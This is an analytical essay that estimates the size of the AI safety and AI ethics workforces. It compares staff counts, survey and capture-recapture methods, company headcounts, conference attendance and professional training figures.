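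Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was also "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He was replying to a newsletter reader who had asked whether anyone had counted the people working on each type of AI risk, and he based his answer on his own knowledge of the organisations. He said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but that they had not been published. He thought that many other main risks received less attention than misalignment.

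These figures differ for several reasons. Hilton's 400 is for the end of 2022 and counts only working time spent directly on existential risk. The 1,000 is for 2025 and covers organisations that McAleese could identify as part of the field. Todd gave an order of magnitude, which is consistent with a true number just above 1,000. Qureshi counts people rather than working time, covers more risks, and includes employees of organisations without an AI safety label.

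The wider range of risks probably explains little of the gap between 1,000 and a few thousand. According to 80,000 Hours, only tens of people work directly on preventing AI from concentrating power, and only a handful on how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. Most of the additional people would have to work at universities, companies, governments and policy centres that McAleese left out or only partly counted.

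There are enough such people if the definition is broad. A total of 3,000, for example, would require about 1,900 people beyond McAleese's 1,100. Those 1,900 would be about 2% of the academic computer scientists in Leech's model. The Emerging Technology Observatory happens to class about 2% of AI articles as safety research, though its definition is much broader than that of 80,000 Hours. "A few thousand" is therefore easy to defend as the size of a broadly defined field. It is also plausible as a count of people whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

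### What surveys can measure

The number of replies to a community survey depends on how widely the organisers advertise it and who has a reason to respond, as well as on the size of the community. To estimate that size, the organisers need a sampling frame, a list of everyone they could have asked. If the list has 10,000 people and 10% of a random sample work on AI safety, the list contains about 1,000 people who do. Without the list, 300 replies could come from a field of 600 people or 6,000.

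80,000 Hours has tried something close to a census of people interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It invited them all to fill in a form, whether or not they already worked in the field, and welcomed people in operations, governance, engineering, research and field-building. The form asked for little more than a name, an email address and a CV or LinkedIn profile, and 80,000 Hours offered to share the answers with more than 100 possible employers and co-founders. A version two years earlier covered everyone interested in improving humanity's long-term prospects.

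This works well for finding job candidates but is a poor way to count a workforce. A student hoping to enter the field has a strong reason to respond, while a senior researcher who is happy at DeepMind has very little. The number of forms could therefore be larger or smaller than the number of people working in the field. In 2026, 80,000 Hours moved the form to a permanent portal for its users, where entries can accumulate even if the field stays the same size.

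Other surveys have the same limitation. The 93 researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed came mostly from one conference. In 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk published the answers of 59 attendees who had agreed to make them public. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% named a specific training or community project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work and may find it easier to reach people who entered the field that way, so the true proportion could be lower.

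The sample sizes set a weak lower limit on the size of the field. If several hundred different people who work in the field answered Coefficient Giving's survey, the field has at least that many people.

A survey of researchers who can be listed in advance could give a better estimate. 80,000 Hours cites one from 2023, which asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about the future of AI. If the organisers also asked what share of their working time respondents spent on safety, they could multiply the average by the number of researchers on the list. That would replace Leech's guesses with a measurement, although people who care about safety might be more willing to respond.

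### Estimating the people on no list

Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology, can estimate a population without a complete list. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch shows roughly what share of the whole population the first catch contained. With lists of people, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated population.

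Suppose one list has 600 people from the staff pages of AI safety organisations and another has 400 people who attended a safety conference. If 120 names appear on both, 30% of the conference list is also on the staff list. The staff list then presumably contains about 30% of the whole field, which gives an estimate of 600 / 0.30 = 2,000 people, of whom 880 are on at least one list.

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. This is unlikely to hold in AI safety, because employees of dedicated organisations are also the people most likely to attend the community's conferences. The next example has a true population of 3,000 and lists of the same lengths.

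| Group | True number | On the staff list | On the conference list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of dedicated organisations | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 150 |
| Researchers elsewhere | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| **Total** | **3,000** | **600** | **400** | **155** |

The formula now gives 600 × 400 / 155, or about 1,550, barely half the true number. Both lists missed nearly all the researchers outside the dedicated organisations, so the large overlap makes the field look more fully counted than it is. The estimate could instead be too high if the second list came from a form for job seekers, like the one from 80,000 Hours. Few people with secure positions would be on it, so the overlap would be small.

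Both lists should also cover the same period and use the same inclusion rule, and whoever combines them must match the names correctly. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still can't detect a group that is missing from every list.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI safety, although suitable lists have existed for years. In 2020 Leech gathered four overlapping ones: 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, about 110 researchers in a review of papers from 2019, 400 members of a Google group run by 80,000 Hours, and 778 names in AI Watch. He knew of 37 full-time researchers among the 94, described the Google group as almost entirely junior, and warned that AI Watch contained many inactive people. Anyone comparing the lists would first have to remove people outside the field,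 because each wrong name lengthens a list, usually without adding to the overlap, and so inflates the estimate.

### BlueDot's thousand graduates

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the whole field at 1,100 FTEs. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses on AI safety, has reached over 7,000 people and that "nearly 1,000" of them now work in AI safety full-time. If both figures were counted the same way, about nine in ten people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course.

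That is hard to believe. BlueDot has existed only since 2021, and McAleese had already counted 400 FTEs in 2022. His later count is 700 higher, so even if every additional person had taken a BlueDot course, about 300 graduates would have to come from the earlier workforce or from replacements for people who left.

BlueDot Impact's descriptions suggest that some of the thousand do not work on AI safety in McAleese's sense. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot said it had trained about 5,000 people in technical AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity, and that around 1,000 of them worked in "high-impact jobs". A biosecurity specialist could hold such a job without working on AI, as could an engineer at Anthropic who builds products. If the "nearly 1,000" comes from this figure, the description has become narrower. More recently, BlueDot has claimed over 10,000 alumni and said that 25% of graduates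 find "impactful roles" within six months, which is also a broader category than full-time work on AI safety.

The evidence is firmer for a single course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* counts 123 graduates who now work roughly full-time on AI safety, or 37% of the cohort. BlueDot had a list of everyone who took the course and surveyed them in 2024, so this estimate has a sampling frame. Eighteen of the 123 were already working in the field when the course began, and BlueDot thinks that about 20 would not be in it without the course. The 123 alone would make up 11% of McAleese's total. Applying the 37% to all 7,000 people would give about 2,600, but that isn't justified, because people who joined an early alignment course were probably more committed than the average later student.

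BlueDot Impact's figures are further evidence that McAleese's count is too low. BlueDot says that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. McAleese counts 155 FTEs at these three organisations, including both technical and non-technical staff. Even if only some of the graduates work on safety, they could account for most of the 155, and the three organisations also employ many safety staff who never took a BlueDot course.

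The figures could be consistent if several hundred of the graduates work for employers McAleese did not list, or in teams he undercounted, and some of the others hold jobs he would not class as AI safety. The 80,000 Hours definition allows for this because it covers any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including policy. A graduate who advises a legislator on AI would count under that definition but would not appear in a table of safety organisations.

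Knowing how many of the staff McAleese counted are BlueDot graduates would help to settle the question. If the claim of 1,000 graduates is correct and his 1,100 FTEs represent 1,100 people, an overlap of 500 would mean that the two groups contain 1,600 different people, and capture-recapture would give a field of 2,200. With an overlap of 300, the estimate rises to about 3,700. Both results would fit the "few thousand" from 80,000 Hours, but independence is doubtful here too. BlueDot helps its graduates find jobs at well-known safety organisations, which increases the overlap, while people who joined those organisations before 2021 had less reason to take an introductory course, which reduces it. Counting the overlap is feasible because BlueDot knows who its graduates are and many of the organisations name their staff online.

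## Staff counts at AI companies

Many AI safety organisations name their staff online, but the largest AI companies do not publish how many of their employees work on safety. Outsiders estimate the numbers from job titles, online profiles and research papers. Microsoft has published a figure for its staff in responsible AI, the corporate term for efforts to make AI products fair, safe, private and accountable. That figure includes compliance staff and salespeople as well as researchers, so outsiders still have to estimate how many are researchers.

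### The Glass.ai count

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI about their safety staff. They gave her no figures, so she asked the London firm Glass.ai to investigate. Olson (2026) published the result in March in her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which Mint reprinted.

Glass.ai identified 373 people at four AI companies who worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy, 119 at Anthropic and 254 at the other three. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, also an estimate, so safety staff made up at most 3.4% of the total.

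The firm looked for signs of safety-related work in LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to Mint's version of the column, this work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they do not send users into psychosis. Olson wanted to give the companies the benefit of the doubt, so the search also included safety fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties, and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff".

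Some of these choices make the count too high. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders paid for each flaw they report, and few can be working full-time on one company's safety. They would be among the 373 but probably not among the 11,000 employees, so the 3.4% is not strictly a share of the workforce. Temporary fellows are a smaller problem. Twelve fellows who each stay for four months add 12 to a headcount taken while they are all there, but only four full-time equivalents over the year. Olson does not say how many of the 373 were fellows or bounty participants, so readers cannot subtract them.

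Generic job titles can make the count too low. A "member of technical staff" might be training models, studying their internals or maintaining servers, and an online search won't reveal which unless the person has written a paper or a detailed profile. Olson expected the analysis to have missed some relevant staff for reasons like this.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the estimates were too low, but again gave no numbers. Anthropic said 119 "materially understates" how many of its people reduce risks from advanced AI as their day job, and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

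These companies know who is on their payrolls, so their objections carry some weight. But they also benefit from appearing to employ many safety staff, so they would have had little reason to complain about a figure that was too high. Anthropic's point about safety work in other teams is reasonable, but it does not explain why the company could not give a number. Microsoft also says no single team can be responsible for responsible AI, but it has published a count.

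### Why Glass.ai found more people than McAleese

In September 2025, McAleese listed 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, or 105 including non-technical staff. Glass.ai found about three times as many people at Anthropic as McAleese did.

The gap for OpenAI and Google DeepMind must also be large, although the column gives no separate figures for them. McAleese lists 65 FTEs at the two companies, including non-technical staff. Glass.ai's count would match his only if xAI had the remaining 189 of the 254 people, far more than Anthropic. That is very unlikely, since a reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* who works in AI governance described xAI's safety and governance staff as smaller than those of the other companies.

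The six months between the two counts explain little of the difference. McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety FTEs was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the three companies' 85 would have grown to about 94 by March 2026. Even if the companies had doubled their teams, they would have had only 170. His figures may have been somewhat old when he published them, but they would have had to be years out of date to account for the gap on their own.

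The inclusion rules matter much more. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese counted only full-time technical safety and interpretability teams, partly from their published research. Glass.ai also counted people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, whether or not they published anything. At a company with four interpretability researchers, five security engineers and three people who study how chatbots affect vulnerable users, McAleese would probably count four technical FTEs, while Glass.ai would count 12 safety staff. This is the same threefold gap as at Anthropic, and it would arise even if both agreed on what each person does.

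Anyone estimating staff counts at Google DeepMind also has to decide which parts of Google to include. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended better coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team, which suggests that some people who deal with DeepMind's risks work elsewhere in Google. A search for DeepMind employees could miss them.

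The three companies probably had more than 85 technical safety researchers in early 2026, since people familiar with the companies thought McAleese's entries were too low. They probably also had far fewer than 373, a count that includes xAI, security staff and some people who were not employees. The companies complained that the count was too low, but they were talking about safety work of every kind.

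The choice between the two counts has a limited effect on estimates of the whole field's size. Replacing McAleese's 105 FTEs with all 373 people would raise his total from about 1,100 to about 1,370, but it would also count staff at these companies more loosely than everyone else on his list. If a few thousand people work on AI safety, most of those he missed must work outside the leading AI companies, unless Glass.ai missed several times as many staff as it found.

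### Safety staff as a share of the company

Olson's main argument is that the companies have few safety staff relative to the money they spend on making their systems more powerful. The 3.4% figure is a poor measure of that because many of the 11,000 employees work on neither.

Sales staff are a growing part of the total. Epoch AI analysed the companies' job advertisements and found that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose over about a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these were technical jobs helping clients to use AI, so even a count of engineers would include people who do not help build more powerful models. If a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, hires 500 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 3.3%, although the balance between safety and capability research has not changed.

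It would be better to compare safety researchers with the researchers who make models more capable, but the companies do not publish that figure either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures the share of safety work in the companies' research output. Its author is confident in the measurement but doubts that it says much about what the companies devote to safety. That doubt is reasonable, because a company has commercial reasons to keep its best training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide a paper on safety. Published research therefore probably makes the safety share look too large.

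Computing power is another possible measure. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. By any plausible count, the team made up less than 20% of OpenAI's staff, so the commitment would have looked much smaller by headcount. The promise was also a poor guide to what followed, since within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to Mint.

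Small numbers of people can also do important work. Olson points out that one person was the main author of the 84-page moral guidelines Anthropic wrote for its AI system, Claude. She adds that a core team of about a dozen, out of about 4,000 staff at DeepMind, did most of the protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize. She uses these examples to argue that AI companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian efforts. The protein research equally supports the conclusion that a dozen people with enough computing power and support can solve a major problem. A low headcount is evidence that a company gives safety a low priority, but weak evidence of how much its safety researchers achieve.

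### Microsoft's 400

According to Microsoft's first annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company's "responsible AI community" grew 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 people to over 400. More than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time.

Much of the work done by the 408 people would count as AI ethics, but some would count as AI safety and some as ordinary computer security. Microsoft's six principles for AI are transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. The total therefore includes both engineers who test whether a chatbot produces stereotypes and engineers who try to make it reveal confidential data. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, does both kinds of test.

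Only some of the 408 community members are researchers. Others work in policy, engineering, sales and other functions. Some are experts on a subject such as fairness, while others set up procedures and make sure that product teams comply with them. Microsoft has more than 140 "Responsible AI Champions", whom senior managers choose from their own parts of the company to advise colleagues on its internal rules. The Champions evidently make up about a third of the 408, since Microsoft describes them as training the other members of the community.

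The Champions may also account for much of the growth. More than 50 of them joined the programme in 2023, and the whole community grew by about 58 in the second half of that year. Microsoft says it also added full-time staff for red teaming, shared infrastructure and pre-launch product checks, but its figures do not separate these sources of growth. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that the new members included both existing employees and new hires.

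Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, on the need to hire new people, move more existing staff to responsible AI full-time and train others across the company. Reassigning an employee adds to Microsoft's count of responsible AI staff just as hiring a specialist does, but it doesn't bring anyone new with AI ethics experience into the company.

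The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, guessed in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the 400 people amounted to 300 full-time equivalents. It compared that figure with the 7,133 AI employees that Glass.ai had counted at Microsoft in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsibility.

The guess of 300 is probably high. If half the 408 are full-time, the other 204 would have to spend almost half their working time on responsible AI for the total to reach 300. Someone who advises colleagues alongside another job may well spend much less. If the part-time members average 10% of their time, the total is about 224 FTEs, or 3% of the AI workforce. More than half of the members are full-time, so the total could be somewhat higher.

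The 3% or 4% at Microsoft isn't directly comparable to the 3.4% at the four AI companies because the percentages have different denominators. Microsoft's is a share of its AI employees, while Olson's is a share of everyone who works at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft's count also includes a lot of routine compliance work.

### Dissolved teams

Microsoft dissolved its Ethics and Society team in 2023, the same year its responsible AI staff grew to over 400. Bloomberg Law describes this as part of wider tech industry layoffs that "gutted" trust and safety teams at companies including Meta and Google.

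The number of AI ethics specialists at Microsoft could have fallen while the number of people with some responsibility for AI ethics rose. The company's growth figure covers only the second half of 2023, so it would not show losses from earlier in the year. People from the dissolved team may have moved elsewhere in the company and still be among the 400. If some of them left, a few newly appointed Champions would be enough to replace them in the total.

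The effect of the cuts at Meta and Google on the size of the AI ethics field is harder to judge, because trust and safety teams mostly deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content on a company's services. Some team members study how algorithms treat different groups, but many enforce rules on what users may post. Counting every lost trust and safety job as the loss of an AI ethics researcher would greatly overstate the decline in the field.

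Companies have also dissolved AI safety teams, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". Eight months later, OpenAI told Olson that its safety teams were large and growing. It may have been rebuilding that capacity, or it may have been hiring people to make its products safe for users while doing less research on the long-term control of AI. A total for "safety staff" would not show which.

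### Companies that publish research

Publication records can help distinguish researchers from other responsible AI staff. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) covers more than six million peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022, so its data predate most of the recent growth in generative AI. About 680,000 of the papers came from companies with at least one AI patent, and most of the others came from 100 leading American universities. The study used a trained classifier, keywords and a language model to find the papers on responsible AI.

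Only 34.5% of the companies that had published any AI research had published on responsible AI. The leading AI companies published less of it than their ordinary AI research would suggest, and less than leading universities did, though a few companies matched the best universities. Corporate papers also covered a narrower range of subjects and dealt less with moral questions and the environment.

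The study treats the ethical and social effects of AI as one subject, and its examples of good corporate work include Anthropic's research on interpretability and on training models to follow written principles. Most estimators would count both as technical AI safety. The 34.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these companies that had published peer-reviewed AI ethics research, unless the classifiers missed some papers.

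Almost two thirds of the companies had published AI research but nothing on responsible AI. Some may still have employed people to check products for bias or deal with regulators. These people would appear in a staff count like Microsoft's but not in a count of authors. Estimates of the size of AI ethics therefore depend on which count is used, because a company that does no research on the subject can still have a large compliance department.

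Companies also seemed to make little use of the research when they developed products. The study examined more than 32 million citations from patents to scientific papers and found that industry patents rarely cited work on responsible AI. This is only indirect evidence, since a company can change a product in response to fairness research without patenting anything. Still, it suggests that responsible AI researchers and the people who develop commercial products often work quite separately.

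### Work that staff counts miss

Microsoft's more recent figures show how much reviewing a company can do without adding specialists. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. It also reviewed more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that could affect a person's access to healthcare. These made up nearly a quarter of the Sensitive Use cases it has handled since 2019.

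Many people who contribute to this work have other jobs. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including security and product development, helped rewrite the company's internal standard for responsible AI. Counting only specialists would leave out many of them, but counting everyone involved would give a few weeks of advice the same weight as a full-time job.

The people who check AI systems can also be hard to separate from those who build them. Microsoft's responsible AI community includes employees who develop custom AI systems for customers, and these employees submitted about 30% of the Sensitive Use cases. They know the company's rules and presumably help to apply them, but they mainly build systems that others must review.

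Outside organisations do some of the work. Over the year, Microsoft used ten firms with general experience of testing AI for risks, and another eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological and cyber weapons. It has also formed a testing alliance with 18 universities. The people who work for these organisations are not on Microsoft's staff, and some may already appear in tallies of AI safety organisations. If Microsoft replaced an outside firm with its own employees, its staff count would rise even if the amount of testing stayed the same.

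Automation further weakens the link between the number of staff and the amount of safety work done. Microsoft has built software that breaks a described risk into testable parts, writes the test questions, labels the AI system's answers and calculates the results. Policy and subject experts still supervise the process. Employees who want to release a product now answer a short set of factual questions, and software directs them to the rules that apply. One expert can therefore cover more systems than before. As AI systems do more of the testing and research, two companies with 100 safety staff each could do very different amounts of safety work, depending on their software and how much computing power they give it.

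## Conference, membership and institute counts for AI ethics

Counts of company staff miss the many AI ethics researchers who work at universities and non-profits. An estimate of the whole field in full-time equivalents would be more useful, but none is easy to find. One may exist in a funder's files or a consultant's report, but searches mostly turn up counts of AI safety researchers, such as Hilton's. The available numbers cover narrower groups, such as people who attend the field's conferences, buy professional training or work at its best-known institutes.

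### Why there is no regular count

AI safety has regular counts largely because groups such as 80,000 Hours use them to argue that the problem is neglected. Some readers also want to compare problems, and one asked Hilton to add a similar estimate for at least one other cause to make his numbers easier to interpret. AI ethics would have been an obvious choice for the comparison.

People in AI ethics seem to use this argument less. They more often start from a harm that has already happened, such as a hiring system that rejects qualified women. The case for fixing that system is the same whether 500 or 5,000 people study algorithmic fairness, so there is little reason to count them.

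The AI ethics community does study itself, but it has focused on questions other than its size. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) cites earlier research on the FAccT conference's topics and values and on its geographic and intellectual biases. To find out whether a conference neglects scholars from poorer countries, for example, a researcher needs to know who attends, and total attendance is little help.

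AI ethics researchers are also harder to count, because they are spread across many university departments, and a count limited to computer science would miss much of the field. AIES, the other main conference, invites scholars from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, ethics and philosophy, according to AI Matters' *Conference Reports* (2025). FAccT grew out of workshops on machine learning that began in 2014, and it now also covers law, policy and philosophy.

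Counting researchers at dedicated organisations would probably miss a larger share of the field in AI ethics than in AI safety, because AI ethics has stronger academic roots. It would miss, for example, a professor of employment law who writes one article a year on hiring algorithms. Her university lists her under labour law, and she may not think of herself as an AI ethics researcher. McAleese could start his AI safety count with a long list of dedicated organisations, but he acknowledged that it misses people like her.

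### Conference attendance

The first AIES, in New Orleans in February 2018, sold out with over 300 registrations, according to a retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). Because places ran out, the figure may understate how many people wanted to attend. But it may also include AI researchers who were already travelling to New Orleans for AAAI, a large general AI conference held just afterwards.

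Later figures are scarce. AI Matters names the keynote speakers, prizewinners and sponsors of the 2024 AIES in San José, but not the number of attendees. The usual source for attendance at large AI conferences is Stanford University's AI Index. Our World in Data's *Number of attendees* (2026) reproduces the Index's latest series, which covers eleven conferences from 2010 to 2025, but not FAccT or AIES. The previous year's edition covered thirteen conferences, so the selection changes between editions. Yearly attendance figures for FAccT would have to come from older editions or from the organisers.

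FAccT's organisers must have attendance numbers, and they share some budget information. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* that the conference's chairs present a projected budget at a public meeting and later post the final one on FAccT's Slack workspace. If the budget shows income from registration fees, a reader could use it to estimate attendance, but only roughly, because many people pay a reduced fee or nothing.

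FAccT 2025 included 217 peer-reviewed papers, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future of Responsible AI* (2025). Academic conferences usually require at least one author of each paper to register, but the number of papers is not a good substitute for a headcount because one person can present several papers and many attendees present none.

Even an exact attendance figure would include people who do not work on AI ethics. Under the terms that Barocas and Hildebrandt describe, FAccT gives its sponsors free places, from one for $10,000 to eight for $75,000. The nine sponsors of the 2025 conference in Athens, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, would have received between 9 and 72 free places on those terms. Some would have gone to researchers, but a sponsor can also send a lobbyist or a product manager. Journalists can attend too, and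 AIES explicitly welcomes experts from other subjects who are new to AI ethics.

Some FAccT and AIES attendees work on AI safety. A study of red-teaming, which is also a common subject in AI safety, won the best paper award at AIES 2024. Adding attendance at both conferences to a count of people at safety organisations would therefore count some people twice.

Many people in AI ethics attend neither conference. Some cannot afford the trip, although FAccT uses sponsors' money to subsidise registration for PhD students, members of civil society organisations and scholars from economically developing countries. Others prefer a different venue, such as the ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization, which met in Mexico in 2024 and focuses on helping disadvantaged communities. A computer scientist who works on fairness may go only to NeurIPS, which has tens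 of thousands of attendees and does not count fairness researchers separately in its attendance figures.

Online attendance makes conference numbers hard to compare between years. FAccT's organisers expected fewer people to come in person when they also offered an online option, according to the conference's *Sponsorship Policy*. Suppose 800 people attend a conference in person one year, and the next year 600 attend in person and 900 online. Total attendance has almost doubled and in-person attendance has fallen by a quarter, but the number of researchers in the field may not have changed at all.

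Online attendance has also affected counts at much larger conferences. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) attributes a 2021 spike in attendance at ICML, a machine learning conference, to the event being virtual that year. It also warns that online attendance is harder to measure. A person might register and never log in, or watch without registering. ACM announced that the organisers of FAccT 2025 planned to livestream and record more than 250 sessions. The attendance figure might leave out someone who watched ten of the recordings but would include a sponsor's employee who spent an afternoon at the venue, even though the viewer might have learned more.

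### The FAccT Slack channel

The general channel on FAccT's Slack had 1,966 members when Dudy and colleagues wrote their paper. This is the closest available figure to a headcount of the FAccT community, but the number of people who work on AI ethics could be much higher or lower.

Slack channels tend to accumulate members. Suppose a conference has 1,000 attendees every year, of whom 400 are there for the first time. After five years, 2,600 different people will have attended. If they all joined the channel and none left, it would have 2.6 times as many members as the conference has attendees in any one year, and some of those members would have changed careers since joining. But the channel leaves out people who attend only AIES, publish only in law journals or dislike Slack.

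Dudy and colleagues used the figure to judge the response to a poll on what FAccT should become. At the 2025 conference, participants in a small workshop wrote 33 statements about FAccT, and the poll's organisers then invited the wider community to vote on them online and add their own. By 1 July, 36 people had taken part. The number rose to 53 after a reminder on 18 July and to 128 after a final reminder on 31 July.

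The 128 participants equal 6.5% of the channel's membership, but some may not have been members, because the invitations also went to a mailing list. Dudy and colleagues say they cannot tell how well the participants represent the community. The number of participants more than doubled in the two weeks after the last reminder, so the total depended heavily on how often the organisers asked.

The channel would be more useful as a sampling frame. The organisers could pick 200 members at random, ask each what share of their working time they spend on AI ethics, and keep asking until most had replied. If half the members worked on AI ethics and those people spent an average of 40% of their time on it, the channel would represent about 390 FTEs:

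1,966 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 393

Both percentages are invented, but a survey could replace them with real ones. The survey would still miss everyone who is not on the channel. To estimate how many people that is, the organisers could compare the membership with a second list and apply the capture-recapture formula. FAccT already has a database of attendees who agreed to share their names and contact details with sponsors. They did not agree to be part of a study of the field's size, so the organisers would probably have to make the comparison themselves and publish only the totals.

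### Professional bodies

The largest figure with any connection to AI ethics comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body. It sold its 10,000th training course for AI governance professionals in October 2024, according to IAPP's *AI governance professionals* (2024). Here, AI governance means an organisation's own rules and checks for the AI it builds or uses, whereas AI safety tallies use the term for research and policy work on how governments and companies should control very capable AI.

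The 10,000 figure is the number of courses sold. Some buyers may not have finished the course, and others may have finished it but not passed the certificate exam or found a job that uses it. Many people also do this work without having taken the course. The figure is two years old, so the current total must be higher.

Most of these people are probably practitioners who apply rules and research findings, not researchers who produce them. In one survey, IAPP found that 57% of privacy departments had taken on additional responsibility for AI governance. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of the organisations surveyed, and more than 85% of those that used AI, were working on AI governance. Ethics is one of many departments the report lists, along with legal, security, information technology and audit.

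According to IAPP, companies tend to build these teams gradually, first giving the work to existing employees and later hiring senior managers, often with experience in a related area such as privacy. Such a team, like Microsoft's responsible AI staff, can grow without the company hiring anyone who has done research on AI ethics.

Both researchers and non-researchers can truthfully say that they work on responsible AI. For example, a privacy lawyer at a bank might check whether a system for screening loan applicants is legal, ask the supplier for the system's error rates and record the bank's decision. A researcher might find that the supplier's measure of error misses discrimination against older applicants, and develop a better one. Only the researcher's work adds to what is known about fairness, though the lawyer's could protect more people that year.

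The difference has a large effect on any total. If all 10,000 buyers spent a tenth of their time on AI governance, that would be 1,000 FTEs of practical work. If one in a hundred of them spent half their time on research, that would be only 50 FTEs of research. These shares are invented too, since the sales figure doesn't show how buyers spend their time.

It would be unfair to exclude every practitioner from AI ethics while including practitioners in AI safety. McAleese's non-technical total includes advocates and European AI Office officials, many of whom do no research. But he decides whom to count by their employer. Under an equivalent rule for AI ethics, a campaigner at an algorithmic fairness institute would count and the bank's lawyer would not, because a bank is not an AI ethics organisation. A comparison of the two fields could reasonably use this rule for both or count only researchers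 in both, but comparing 10,000 training sales with McAleese's 1,100 FTEs would do neither.

### A small illustration with institutes

Applying McAleese's method to a few AI ethics institutes illustrates how such a tally would work but does not estimate the size of the field. His rule in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, adapted to AI ethics, includes an institute if it focuses on AI ethics or contributes significantly to it.

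Three suitable institutes are already on his list. One of them, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has 25 FTEs. A quarter of these may be devoted to very advanced AI, and subtracting them leaves about 19 for governance, ethics and the humanities.

The Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League would also qualify. The table uses an assumed range of 5 to 40 FTEs in AI ethics for each. This range only shows how much the total depends on these organizations and is not based on their actual staff numbers.

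| Institute | FTEs in AI ethics | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | 15 | McAleese's guess, 2025 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | McAleese's guess, 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | about 19 | McAleese's guess, less a quarter |
| Three other institutes | 15–120 | Assumed, 5–40 each |
| **Total** | **about 64–169** | |

The first three figures are also uncertain. McAleese tried to count only the staff at each institute who work on AI safety. If his 15 for the Ada Lovelace Institute left out people who study, say, the use of health data, the number working on AI ethics could be higher. It could also be lower, since he may have guessed too high or included staff whose work has little to do with either field.

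To replace the assumed range with real numbers, an estimator would need to check which of the people listed on each institute's website have jobs elsewhere and which work mainly on AI. Suppose a team page shows 40 people, of whom ten are advisers or visiting fellows with jobs elsewhere. If half of the other 30 work mainly on AI, the institute has about 15 FTEs in AI ethics. The estimator should also record the date of each count, because a fellowship programme that starts in September can make an institute look much larger in October than in August.

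These six institutes are a small part of the field. The illustration leaves out company teams, regulators, journalists, independent researchers, every other non-profit and, most importantly, university researchers outside the Leverhulme Centre.

A fairly small number of academics could provide more working time on AI ethics than the institutes. The three institutes with figures from McAleese have about 49 FTEs between them. If 50 universities each had two professors who spent half their time on AI ethics, those professors would provide 50 FTEs, and none of them would appear on a list of AI ethics organisations.

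## Authors counted by one method in both fields

Counts of authors in conference proceedings can include professors who write about AI safety or ethics but aren't on the staff list of any organisation in either field. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used such counts in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* for what seems to be the most direct comparison of the number of people in the two fields. They found about 1.3 authors who wrote only on safety for each author who wrote only on ethics. But thousands of other authors fell into both fields, and counting them all as ethics researchers would put ethics ahead.

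### Selecting the papers

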